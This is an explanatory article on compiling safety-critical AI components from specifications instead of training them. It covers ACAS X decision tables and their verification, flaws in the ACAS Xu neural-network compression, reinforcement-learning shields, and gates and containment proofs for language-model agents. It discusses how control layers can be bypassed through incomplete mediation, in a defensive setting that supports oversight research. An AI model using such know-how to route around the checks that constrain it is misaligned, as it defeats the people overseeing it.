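# Could safety-critical parts of AI systems be compiled from specifications rather than trained?

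## What it means to compile a component instead of training it

Most AI systems contain both trained and engineered software. To train a part, engineers choose a flexible mathematical function, usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a training algorithm adjusts those numbers until the function does well on data or earns a high reward. To engineer a part, people specify what it must do, and they, or a machine working from the specification, write a program that does it. A self-driving car may recognise pedestrians with a neural network and limit its speed with a formula. An AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, may generate a request to send a payment, while a few lines of fixed code determine whether the payment goes out. The question is how many of the safety-critical parts, those whose failure can injure people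 or do serious damage, can be engineered this way, and what a system gains if they are.

A *trained component* gets its behaviour from fitting parameters to data or reward. A *specification* is an exact description of what a component must or must not do, written in logic, code or mathematics. A *compiled component* is one that a translator, synthesis algorithm or offline optimiser produces from a specification, without training on data.

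A thermostat can be specified in one sentence: switch the heating on below 19 °C, switch it off above 21 °C, and in between leave it as it is. A programmer can turn this into three lines of code, and anyone can check them because there are only three cases. Someone could instead record a year of temperatures and switchings from this thermostat and train a small network to reproduce them. On an ordinary winter evening, nobody could tell the two devices apart. But if the house never fell below 12 °C that year, the training doesn't determine what the network does at 3 °C. The network will probably switch the heating on, whereas anyone can see from the rule that the thermostat will.

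The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned component's specification as its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. The thermostat rule has different gaps. It covers every temperature but has no instruction for when the sensor returns no reading. It also acts on whatever number the sensor delivers, so a lamp that warms the sensor can leave the house cold.

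Engineers who build aircraft controls or reactor shutdown systems have long preferred small parts with exact specifications, because their method starts from a specification. They list the hazards, write requirements for each one, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. The demands are stricter for parts that are more critical to safety. The National Academies committee contrasts an error rate of 5 percent, excellent on ImageNet (a standard test of image recognition), with the failure rates below one in a billion that existing methods allow for critical subsystems. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since one is per image and the other is for a whole subsystem, but the committee thought the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning outright.

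Training is still needed for jobs that nobody can specify. The committee's example is recognizing a car in a camera image. No known formula over pixels holds for exactly the images that contain cars. An engineer can specify the distance a vehicle must keep from any obstacle, but not what an obstacle looks like. Language is no easier, since whether a message is a threat or a joke depends on who sends it to whom and on what they both know. This is a problem for compiling the safety-critical parts, because they often depend on perception and language for their inputs.

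### Three senses of "compiled"

In the plainest sense, compiling a component means that a person writes a rule and a machine translates it into running code that does the same thing. *X-by-Construction Meets AI* (Ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict form of this called correctness-by-construction, in which tools refine a specification step by step into code, and testing at the end serves only to check the process. If the rules start as a *written policy*, meaning an organisation's rules in ordinary language, somebody has to make them exact first. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model for this step when compiling written policies into checks on an agent's actions. The learned model helps to produce the checks but takes no part in running them.

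Synthesis starts further back. The engineer states only the condition that must hold, usually in temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually"), and describes what the surroundings can do. An algorithm then works out a controller. For a condition of the form "always stay within the safe states" the algorithm is short. It treats the problem as a game between the controller and the surroundings, begins with the set W₀ of all safe states, and repeatedly computes

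Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : some action keeps the system in Wₖ, whatever the surroundings do }

until the set stops shrinking. Every state that remains has at least one action that keeps the system inside the set, and the controller always picks such an action.

Suppose the thermostat must never let a nursery go above 25 °C. Each minute with the boiler on adds at most one degree and leaves the radiator hot. In the first minute after the boiler goes off, the hot radiator can add one more degree, and then the room stops warming. A room at 25 °C with a hot radiator may therefore reach 26 °C whatever the controller does, so the algorithm rules out that state. The boiler must then be off at 24 °C, because another minute of heating could lead to that state. At 23 °C it may still run. A programmer who translated the requirement directly would probably have written "switch off at 25", which could let the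 room reach 26 °C.

The third sense is the computation of a decision table from a model with probabilities. Engineers divide the possible situations into a finite list of states, estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and put a cost on bad outcomes and on needless interventions. An optimiser then computes, for each state s and action a, the expected total cost

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

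where c is the immediate cost, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the minimum runs over the actions a′ available there. All this happens in advance. The finished device only looks up the cheapest action for the state it is in, as aircraft collision-avoidance systems of this type do. The mathematical setting, a Markov decision process, is also the usual one for reinforcement learning (training by reward), with the difference, as the National Academies committee notes, that in reinforcement learning the transitions and rewards have to be learned through interaction.

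Synthesis and decision tables both depend on a *world model*, the mathematical description of the environment on which a guarantee rests. A synthesised controller never breaks its condition as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. If the nursery radiator can add two degrees after the boiler goes off, and the model doesn't allow for this, the guarantee no longer holds. A decision table gives the best result on average, so in some states it may choose an action that carries a small risk of harm. Translation needs no world model, but it guarantees only that the code matches the rule, and the rule may be a bad one.

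Compiling a component is different from checking a network after training. *Verification* is proof that a component meets its specification in every case the specification covers, and engineers can attempt it on any component, compiled or trained. With a trained component, they look for a proof after training has set the parameters, and they may not find one. If they find a violation, they can retrain, but they have no assurance that the next network will pass. The thermostat network is easy to verify because engineers can try every reading from −10 to 30 °C in tenths of a degree, with the heating on and with it off, in 802 runs. A camera image has far too many possible values for that. Some methods certify a network against small changes to an image's pixels, but the National Academies committee found that they cover very restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks, so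 engineers have to rely on tests. Even when a trained network passes verification, its behaviour outside the proved property remains as uncertain as before.

### Where a compiled part can sit

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a function from situations to actions. The most radical use of a compiled part is to replace a learned policy, so that a table or a readable program picks the actions instead of a network. A compiled part can also sit inside a network, for instance as a final layer that adjusts the output until it satisfies a logical rule, or as a block of parameters that a translator computed from a program.

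More often, engineers leave the learned part unchanged and add a component that can block or override its actions. A *shield* is synthesised from a specification and blocks or replaces a policy's unsafe actions. A *backup controller* is a simple, trusted controller that takes over when a monitor predicts danger. Language-model agents usually have a *gate*, a deterministic check that allows or refuses a tool call before it runs. The compiled part can also be a checker that accepts or rejects a finished product, such as a mathematical proof, regardless of how the AI produced it.

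When the compiled component sits around the actions or at the end, it and the learned part have separate jobs. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work with many agents, is built around this separation. Its learned and symbolic components hold different authority, and the system does not blend them into a single decision. A safety argument then need not depend on the quality of the learned part. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) remove that dependence entirely. They prove properties of the software layer through which an agent acts, and they model the AI as a procedure that may return any action of the permitted type. The layer must behave correctly for every such action, so the proof holds whether the model is clever, badly trained or hostile. The method applies only to properties that can be stated in terms of actions and system state, which excludes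 truthfulness.

### Three questions, and a bound

Each arrangement raises the same three questions. One is how large the *capability cost* is, meaning how much performance on legitimate tasks is lost by adding or substituting a compiled part. A gate that refuses every payment is perfectly safe but useless, so a safety figure means little without this number.

A system can also fail at the *interface*, where values pass between a learned part and a compiled part. Suppose a car is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. The rule is exact, but if the car relies on a trained vision component to detect fog, the rule will be misapplied when that component makes a mistake. Similarly, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, acknowledges that some checks depend on a learned classifier, such as one that sorts data by its content.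 In these checks, only the steps after the classifier's verdict are deterministic.

A compiled check constrains the behaviour of the whole system only if every relevant action passes through it, a property called *complete mediation*. A gate on the payment tool does little good if the agent can also contact the bank from a terminal. Computer security has worked with this idea for half a century. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) took three requirements from a 1972 study for the Air Force: the mechanism that checks access must be tamperproof, it must always run, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. A current US catalogue of security controls repeats them almost word for word, in an entry reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*.

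A simple inequality ties these concerns together. Let "harm" mean harm of the kind the compiled part is there to prevent. If the rule covers the case, the inputs are right, the action reaches the check and the component follows its rule, then the harm does not happen. So whenever it does happen, at least one of those four conditions has failed, and the chance of harm is at most the sum of the four chances of failure:

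P(harm) ≤ P(rule omits the case) + P(inputs are wrong) + P(action never reaches the check) + P(component departs from its rule)

The inequality holds whether or not the failures are independent. The example below applies it to one night in the nursery, using made-up probabilities.

| What goes wrong | In the nursery | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The rule omits the case | Evening sun heats the room, and no rule covers the blinds | 0.1% |
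| The inputs are wrong | The sensor hangs in a draught and reads too low | 1% |
| The action never reaches the check | Someone plugs in an electric heater | 0.01% |
| The component departs from its rule | A programmer typed 42 for 24 | 0.01% |
| Sum | | 1.12% |

Suppose a team proves the code correct. The chance of a coding error falls to zero, and the bound falls from 1.12% to 1.11%. Moving the sensor out of the draught for half the nights would have brought it to 0.62%. The true chance may be well below the bound, since a sensor that reads low does no damage on most nights. If there is an adversary, though, the bound can be too low. Someone who finds the one route around a check will use it every time, so a 0.01% chance estimated from ordinary use no longer applies.

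Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems in *Out of control* (2003). According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, 44% had an inadequate specification as their primary cause, against 15% for design and implementation. The sample is small, dates from 1995 or earlier, and doesn't involve AI. Still, these were mostly systems that engineers could specify, and they most often went wrong in the specification.

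Even a proof does not quite reduce the chance of error to zero, because it depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold, including what nobody has proved. Moon and Varshney's trusted base contains the safety rules themselves, the definitions that link the mathematical model to the real program, the assumption that every outside effect passes through the modelled interface, the proof tool and its compiler, and a small piece of connecting code, but not the AI model.

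Formally verified systems can still have bugs outside the parts that were proved. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. Faria (2017), quoting the paper on a system-safety mailing list, pointed out that the bugs were in the specifications, the connecting code and the auxiliary tools, and that more than eight months of work, including a deliberate search for protocol bugs, found none in the proved protocols.

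*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on the blog kirancodes.me, describes a newer case, in which the author set an AI agent to attack lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing exactly undoes compressing. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the program and its proof are written, and a denial-of-service flaw in an unverified file parser. In both cases, the proofs held and the faults were outside what they covered. The Department of Defense criteria addressed this problem in 1985, stating that designers should keep the trusted base as simple as its functions permit, because the more code it contains, the harder it is to be confident in it.

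## Decision tables computed for aircraft collision avoidance

Large airliners carry a device that warns pilots when another aircraft is about to come too close and tells them to climb, descend or keep their vertical speed within a limit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started work on it after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s. The present device, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), looks up its advice in a table of scores that a computer calculated beforehand from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), lists the gains as a lower risk of near-collision and fewer unnecessary alerts. Reducing alerts matters because planners want aircraft to fly closer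 together, and FlightGlobal reports that TCAS would then go off too often.

Engineers computed one member of the family, ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft, as a table and later trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the storage space. Researchers can therefore compare a compiled and a trained version of the same function.

### How engineers compute the table

The tables are computed from a Markov decision process of the kind described in the previous section. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, a state records the other aircraft's relative height, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, their relative horizontal motion and the last advisory. The actions are sixteen vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", plus "clear of conflict", which places no restriction on the pilot. The probabilities describe how each aircraft is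 likely to move next, with and without an advisory. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include the last advisory if it affects what should happen next.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, describe a very large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and a small penalty for each advisory. Advisories are penalized because pilots would not accept a system that constantly interrupted them.

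Dynamic programming then finds the best action for every state by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. No decisions remain at that point, so each state's cost is either zero or the full penalty. One step earlier, each action leads to states whose costs the computer has already calculated. It applies the formula for Q from the previous section to each action, keeps the lowest total as the state's cost, and moves back another step.

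Here is one such step with invented numbers. Two aircraft are ten seconds from their closest approach, issuing an advisory carries a penalty of 5, and the computer has already worked out the penalties for five seconds later.

| Situation five seconds later | Cost from there on | Chance with no advisory | Chance with "climb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 200 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Close in altitude | 20 | 10% | 5% |
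| Well apart | 0 | 88% | 94.5% |

Q(no advisory) = 0 + 0.02 · 200 + 0.10 · 20 + 0.88 · 0 = 6

Q(climb) = 5 + 0.005 · 200 + 0.05 · 20 + 0.945 · 0 = 7

The best entry for this state is "no advisory", even though a climb would make a collision less likely. The later costs are computed on the assumption that the system will choose well in five seconds' time, so it can wait. If engineers penalised collisions more heavily, doubling both the 200 and the 20, the cost would be 12 for waiting and 9 for climbing, and the system would alert at once. The engineers who set the penalties therefore decide whether the system alerts early or rarely.

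The finished Xa logic consists of two tables that the device uses in sequence, with about 0.7 million and 38 million grid points. Together they cover 648.6 billion combinations. Aircraft rarely sit exactly on a grid point, so the device interpolates between the neighbouring scores. It also adjusts the result in flight for factors the model leaves out, such as how close the ground is.

### Which versions regulators allow

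ACAS Xa has a full set of approvals. EUROCAE (2023), the European body for avionics standards, revised its technical standard in June 2023. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) permits Xa in US airspace, with or without an add-on called Xo for operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets airliners carry Xa in place of the latest TCAS. Adoption came more slowly. According to Maggard, no manufacturer had applied for certification under the FAA's equipment standard as of September 2023. By May 2026, airlines were installing Xa as they renewed their avionics, Bianco writes in the trade column *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*.

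The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, is less far along. RTCA published its *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* in 2020, and the standard remains active, but Maggard still listed Xu as in development in 2023. Neither the FAA circular nor the EU equipment rule covers unmanned aircraft.

Even on an airliner, the table does not fully constrain what the aircraft does, because it only advises the pilots, who have to carry out the manoeuvre. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. TCAS also relies on the other aircraft's transponder, the radio unit that reports its altitude. The FAA circular warns that a wrong altitude can produce wrong advice or none, and an aircraft whose transponder doesn't report altitude never triggers a climb or descend advisory. Maggard recalls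 a 2006 collision in Brazil in which one crew had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were off, so neither aircraft received a warning, and a better table would not have helped. In the four-part bound of the previous section, these accidents fall under the terms for wrong inputs and for actions that never reach the check.

The rule itself can also leave out cases. For example, the device withholds advisories below certain altitudes. After an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, asked the FAA to study whether Xa could safely alert at lower altitudes. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, a NASA study, collected pilots' opinions on such a change. The NTSB also recommended for the first time that the FAA require ACAS X, The Air Current reported. A bill in Congress would require airliners to upgrade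 straight to Xa, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026). The House passed it in April 2026, and AIN's *US House Overwhelmingly Approves Alert Act* (2026) noted that Congress still had to reconcile it with a narrower Senate bill.

### Checking the table against proved safe regions

A table is optimal only for the model and penalties used to compute it. Jeannin and colleagues, working with the ACAS X developers, used a separate standard to determine when the table's advice was safe. For each advisory, they worked out the set of positions from which following it guarantees safety. They could not require the advice to always prevent a collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to avoid one.

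Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The slowest response that still counts as obeying it is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, then to hold it. This gives a path that begins as a parabola and continues as a straight line. A pilot who obeys may be above this path but never below it. Now slide a disc the size of the near-collision zone, 500 feet in radius and 100 feet deep on either side, along the path. If the intruder is always beside or below the disc, it is safe. In symbols, the advisory is safe if at every future time t

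|r − vt| > 500 feet, or h < p(t) − 100 feet

where r is the horizontal distance to the intruder, v the closing speed, h the intruder's height above one's own aircraft at the start, and p(t) the height that one's own aircraft has gained relative to the intruder.

The team used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that no near-collision can occur while every advisory meets this condition. They then extended the regions to cover pilots who react late and advisories that the system later corrects. The proof covers all speeds and accelerations, but it assumes that neither aircraft turns, the intruder keeps its vertical speed constant, and the sensors are perfect.

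With these formulas a computer can check a table entry by arithmetic, without simulating a flight. The project's earlier report, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), covered all 648.6 billion combinations. For pilots who react after three seconds, 97.7% were "safe or unresolvable". The other 2.3%, about 15 billion, were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the test although another advisory would have passed.

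The 97.7% includes states where no advisory passes, so it is easy to misread. The percentage also depends on which states are counted. In the 2016 paper, the team limited this check to the roughly 196 billion states in which no advisory was yet in force, and again found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of the states checked. Another 10 to 13 billion were unresolvable.

Most of the counterexamples are probably less alarming than they sound. The test rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it indefinitely, but ACAS X often waits and strengthens its advice later, as in the invented example. In tests on the full system, ACAS X resolved many of these cases by issuing further advisories. The team therefore devised a second test, which checks whether a later advisory could still make the encounter safe. Between 32 million and 899 million states failed it, depending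 on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration.

Some cases do look like mistakes. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 600 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending. On their present courses they would cross in altitude and pass about 560 feet apart. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off and no further advice comes, they pass about 30 feet apart 20 seconds later. The developers had already found this behaviour in simulations. They traced a similar case to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table and began improving them. Later advice cannot correct a second kind of error. Two aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet above and coming down faster, and the table's advice is to maintain the descent. By the time a new advisory could take effect, even the steepest possible descent would be too slow, whereas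 an immediate climb would have worked.

These entries came from an optimiser working with a coarse model, so the fault is in the specification, not in a programmer's code. Jeannin and colleagues also call their comparison a thorough test, not a verification, because it covers only the grid points. Between those points, interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best one at any neighbouring point. One remedy the team discussed with the developers was to replace any final advisory that fell outside the safe regions, which would amount to putting a shield around the table. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later extended the proofs with a logic for games.

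### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu can advise turns as well as vertical manoeuvres. Its turning table has five possible outputs: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Seven variables describe the encounter. The full table took hundreds of gigabytes. After engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, it still held 600 million numbers in just over 2 GB, while the older certified units could hold perhaps 120 MB. Modern computers can store the thinned table, but recertifying aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

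Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained a network to predict the table's scores, using ordinary supervised learning with the table as the data. Small errors in the scores can change which advisory ranks first, so the researchers penalised the network more heavily for underrating the best advisory or overrating the others. The 2.4 MB network chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million of the 120 million grid points. Decision trees of up to 100 MB disagreed with the table in more than 6% of states.

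The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time intervals and five previous advisories, so that only one runs at a time. In simulation, the first set had 25% more near-collisions than the table. After changes to the training data, the final set performed about as well as the table in 10 million simulated encounters.

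| ACAS Xu turning logic | Table | 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | over 2 GB | under 3 MB |
| Time per advisory, relative to the table | 1 | 0.97 |
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| Encounters where the advice reverses direction | 2.7% | 3.1% |

If all the encounters count equally, the difference in near-collisions is about 20 in 10 million flights, which is too small to show that either version is safer. The networks do have one advantage, which is that their outputs vary smoothly between grid points, where the table uses the nearest entry.

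Bianco writes that the systems on board airliners also compress their tables with neural networks. This seems doubtful, because Julian and colleagues report that a conventional method, which stores repeated blocks of scores only once, was adequate for the Xa tables, and that the larger Xu tables needed something else.

### Why proofs about the networks did not prevent collisions

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) presents a solver that can cover every input to a network, which simulations cannot do. Each unit in these networks computes max(0, x), which is a straight line on either side of zero. If we knew which side each of a network's 300 units was on, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Instead of choosing a combination at the start, the solver lets units temporarily break the max(0, x) rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem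 into two cases only when repairs keep failing. The user describes a violation, and the solver either finds an input that produces it or shows that none exists.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. For 42 networks, they found that the output is never "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead. Another property, about the scores for a distant and slower intruder, held for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four. Checking that property took four and a half days of computing. A check on a single network found an input for which the network's output differed from the table's, and the team planned to fix this by retraining. The solver used rounded arithmetic for speed, so even its positive results were not quite proofs.

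Each of these results concerns one network and one moment. It has the form

N(x) ∈ Y for every x in X

where N is the network, X a range of situations and Y the acceptable outputs. Avoiding a collision is a property of a whole flight. Every second a network issues an advisory, the aircraft moves, and the new position and the advisory together determine the next input and which network will receive it:

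sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, Nₜ(sₜ))

Here sₜ is the position and motion of both aircraft at second t, Nₜ is the network in use, and F is the physics of flight. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. The system is safe if no sequence that starts from a permitted state reaches a collision. The property about an intruder straight ahead holds whether the aircraft turns left, turns right, or turns left now and right a second later, but it doesn't specify where the aircraft will be afterwards. The nursery thermostat had the same problem, since code that correctly switches the boiler off at 25 °C can still let the room reach 26 °C.

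Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They made every assumption in the system's favour: perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of cases. Working backwards from each small set of colliding states, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, ran the networks on the grid cells there, and kept the cells where the networks would have issued the advisory assumed in that calculation. They repeated this until either no cells were left or the path reached back to a distance of 60,760 feet, where the system switches on. A path that reaches that far is a complete flight from a normal start to a collision.

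The search found such flights in under a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one flight, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but that was too late to avoid it. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the networks turned it back into the intruder's path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In a third, the advice flipped from a weak left turn to a strong right after 159 seconds, probably because the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle given to the networks jumps from −180 to 180 degrees.

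Most of these would have been hard to find with random testing. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million random encounters when both aircraft flew at the same altitude, but only about one per 14 batches when the altitudes were converging. They also proved that, with rounding, no collision is possible when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but they found one at 964 feet per second.

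These networks were an early prototype, and the evidence here does not show that any certified product has such flaws. Researchers still use them as a benchmark. *MUC-G4* (2025) uses them to test a method for re-verifying networks after compression, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition. Both methods verify only the network, so their proofs cannot cover the gap that Bak and Tran exposed.

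### What each version costs

Some of these collisions may come from faults in the original table rather than from learning, since Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the table. The range of 60,760 feet, for instance, was a design decision that the networks inherited. Jeannin and colleagues found bad advice in a computed table, but it was the airliner version, which gives vertical advice. Separating the two causes would require running the backward search on the Xu table.

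The difficulties of building and maintaining the two versions are clearer. The table lost almost nothing in performance, but it needed enough memory to require buying new certified hardware. The networks avoided that problem but were harder to change. Engineers tune the table by adding small penalties to its scores in flight, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too soon. When Julian and colleagues applied the same penalties to the networks, the advice barely changed, because training had widened the gap between the best score and the rest. They had to retrain the networks with the penalties included. When they tried to shrink the large network by deleting connections, the advice changed in scattered situations, whereas an engineer can correct one entry in a table without changing the others.

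Bak and Tran suggest keeping the rounding step in the finished product as a compromise for certification. A network that receives only rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, with a finite list of cases that can be searched exhaustively, and it still fits into a few megabytes. They expect it to perform slightly worse. An exhaustive search can still find failures, and over the full range of speeds the rounded system had collisions too.

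## Shields and backup controllers that override a learned policy

One remedy for the errors in the airliner tables was to replace any advice that fell outside the proved safe regions. The same idea works for a policy that a neural network has learned by trial and error, and it is more useful there because such a policy also makes mistakes during training. A shield lets the policy take any action that is safe according to a model of the environment. A backup controller has a single escape maneuver, such as braking to a stop, and takes over at the last moment when that maneuver would still work.

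### From a rule to a game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, worked out how to shield a policy while it learns. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While its inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way. So the engineers can specify safe behaviour exactly, but the learner has to find out which levels save energy.

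The engineers write the rule in temporal logic. "Always p" means that p holds now and at every later step. "Next p" means that p holds one step from now. "p until q" means that q happens at some point and p holds at every step before it, as in "the doors stay locked until the train has stopped". With one step per second, the tank needs only "always" and "next":

always (level > 0 and level < 100)

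always (if the valve is open now and closed next, it is also closed at the two steps after that)

always (if the valve is closed now and open next, it is also open at the two steps after that)

Shields of this kind can enforce only safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps. One example is "the tank never overflows." The rule "someone eventually cleans the tank" is not a safety rule unless it sets a deadline, because without one, someone could always still clean the tank later.

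The engineers also need an abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states that includes everything the real environment might do. The tank's abstraction contains only the level and the limits on how fast it can change, and leaves out energy and temperature. The level can change by 0 to +2 litres per second with the valve open, and by −1 to 0 litres per second with it closed.

An algorithm then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game. Each second the environment picks a new level within those limits, and the controller picks a valve setting. The tank's game has 602 states, each recording the level, the valve's position and how much longer the valve must stay there.

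### Solving the water tank

The algorithm is the shrinking-set calculation from the nursery example. It starts with every state in which the level is between 1 and 99 litres and removes those from which the environment could force a breach.

For the upper limit, the algorithm first removes the states where the valve must stay open for at least one more second and the level is 98 or 99 litres, because the level could reach 100. In the next round, it removes the states where the valve must stay open for two more seconds and the level is 96 or 97, because one second of inflow could lead to a state it has just removed. It keeps the state at 95 because the level can reach only 97 after one second and 99 after two, when the valve can close. The lower limit works the same way, except that the level falls by at most one litre per second. After two rounds, the algorithm finds no more states to remove.

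| Valve | Levels from which safety can always be kept |
|---|---|
| Open, free to close | 1 to 99 |
| Open for at least one more second | 1 to 97 |
| Open for at least two more seconds | 1 to 95 |
| Closed, free to open | 1 to 99 |
| Closed for at least one more second | 2 to 99 |
| Closed for at least two more seconds | 3 to 99 |

The shield can be read off this table. In each state, it allows exactly those actions that lead to another state in the table, however much water flows in or out. Opening a closed valve adds up to 2 litres in the first second, and the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, so the level beforehand can be at most 93 litres. Closing an open valve requires a level of at least 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two limits, neither of which appears in the rule.

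If the learner tries to open the valve at 96 litres, the shield keeps it closed. Usually somebody would be running a tap and the tank would not overflow, but the shield allows for the worst case. The shield is still as permissive as it can be. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, that action could lead to a breach that no later action could prevent.

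Both guarantees depend on the abstraction. If a pipe bursts and 3 litres per second flow in, the game moves to a "paradise state" (the paper's term), which counts as a win for the controller no matter what happens next. This is a sensible way to solve the game, since nobody can plan for behaviour that the model excludes. In the real tank, however, the guarantees no longer hold and the water may overflow.

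### What shields did to learning

A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice when it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on four kinds of task.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Faster |
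| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s | Found the best route in one set-up |
| Car driving round a block | No contact with walls | 2 s | Faster |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without a diver while oxygen remains | – | None |
| Water tank | As above | under 1 s | Same result, reached much sooner |

The shielded learners obeyed the rules throughout training, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end. The shielded learners also learned faster, partly because they could update several estimates after one blocked choice. In the grid worlds, the robot could submit a ranked list of three actions. If the shield rejected all three, the robot updated its estimates for each of them and for the action that replaced them. Heavy penalties for unsafe actions were a poor substitute for a shield, and on the smaller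 grid an unshielded robot trained with them never reached the highest reward.

The main caveat in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper is that a shield requires an approximate model, available in advance, of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable if safety depends on the state of the environment. They also found the modelling effort worthwhile, but their tasks were small and mostly had exact rules of motion.

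Nine years later, the need for a model is still one of the main reasons few people use shields. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, name two obstacles. The first was that shield tools ran from the command line, while most reinforcement learning happens in Python. Their new library fixes this. The second is writing the model, which requires skill in a specialised language and a good sense of what can be left out. Pranger and Könighofer generate models automatically for a family of small grid worlds, but users must still write their own for other environments.

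### When some risk is unavoidable

On an icy road, every action carries some risk, so a shield that allowed only perfectly safe actions would allow none. Pranger and Könighofer's tool therefore computes a risk for each action:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of ever coming to harm from state s′. It is calculated in the same way as the collision-avoidance tables, with a penalty of 1 for harm and 0 for everything else. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one.

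In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards, but it fell in throughout training. In another test, an agent had to reach its goal without being caught by an opponent patrolling a fixed route. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent.

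A threshold of this kind limits the risk of a single action, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but it doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. An agent that takes an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of coming to harm.

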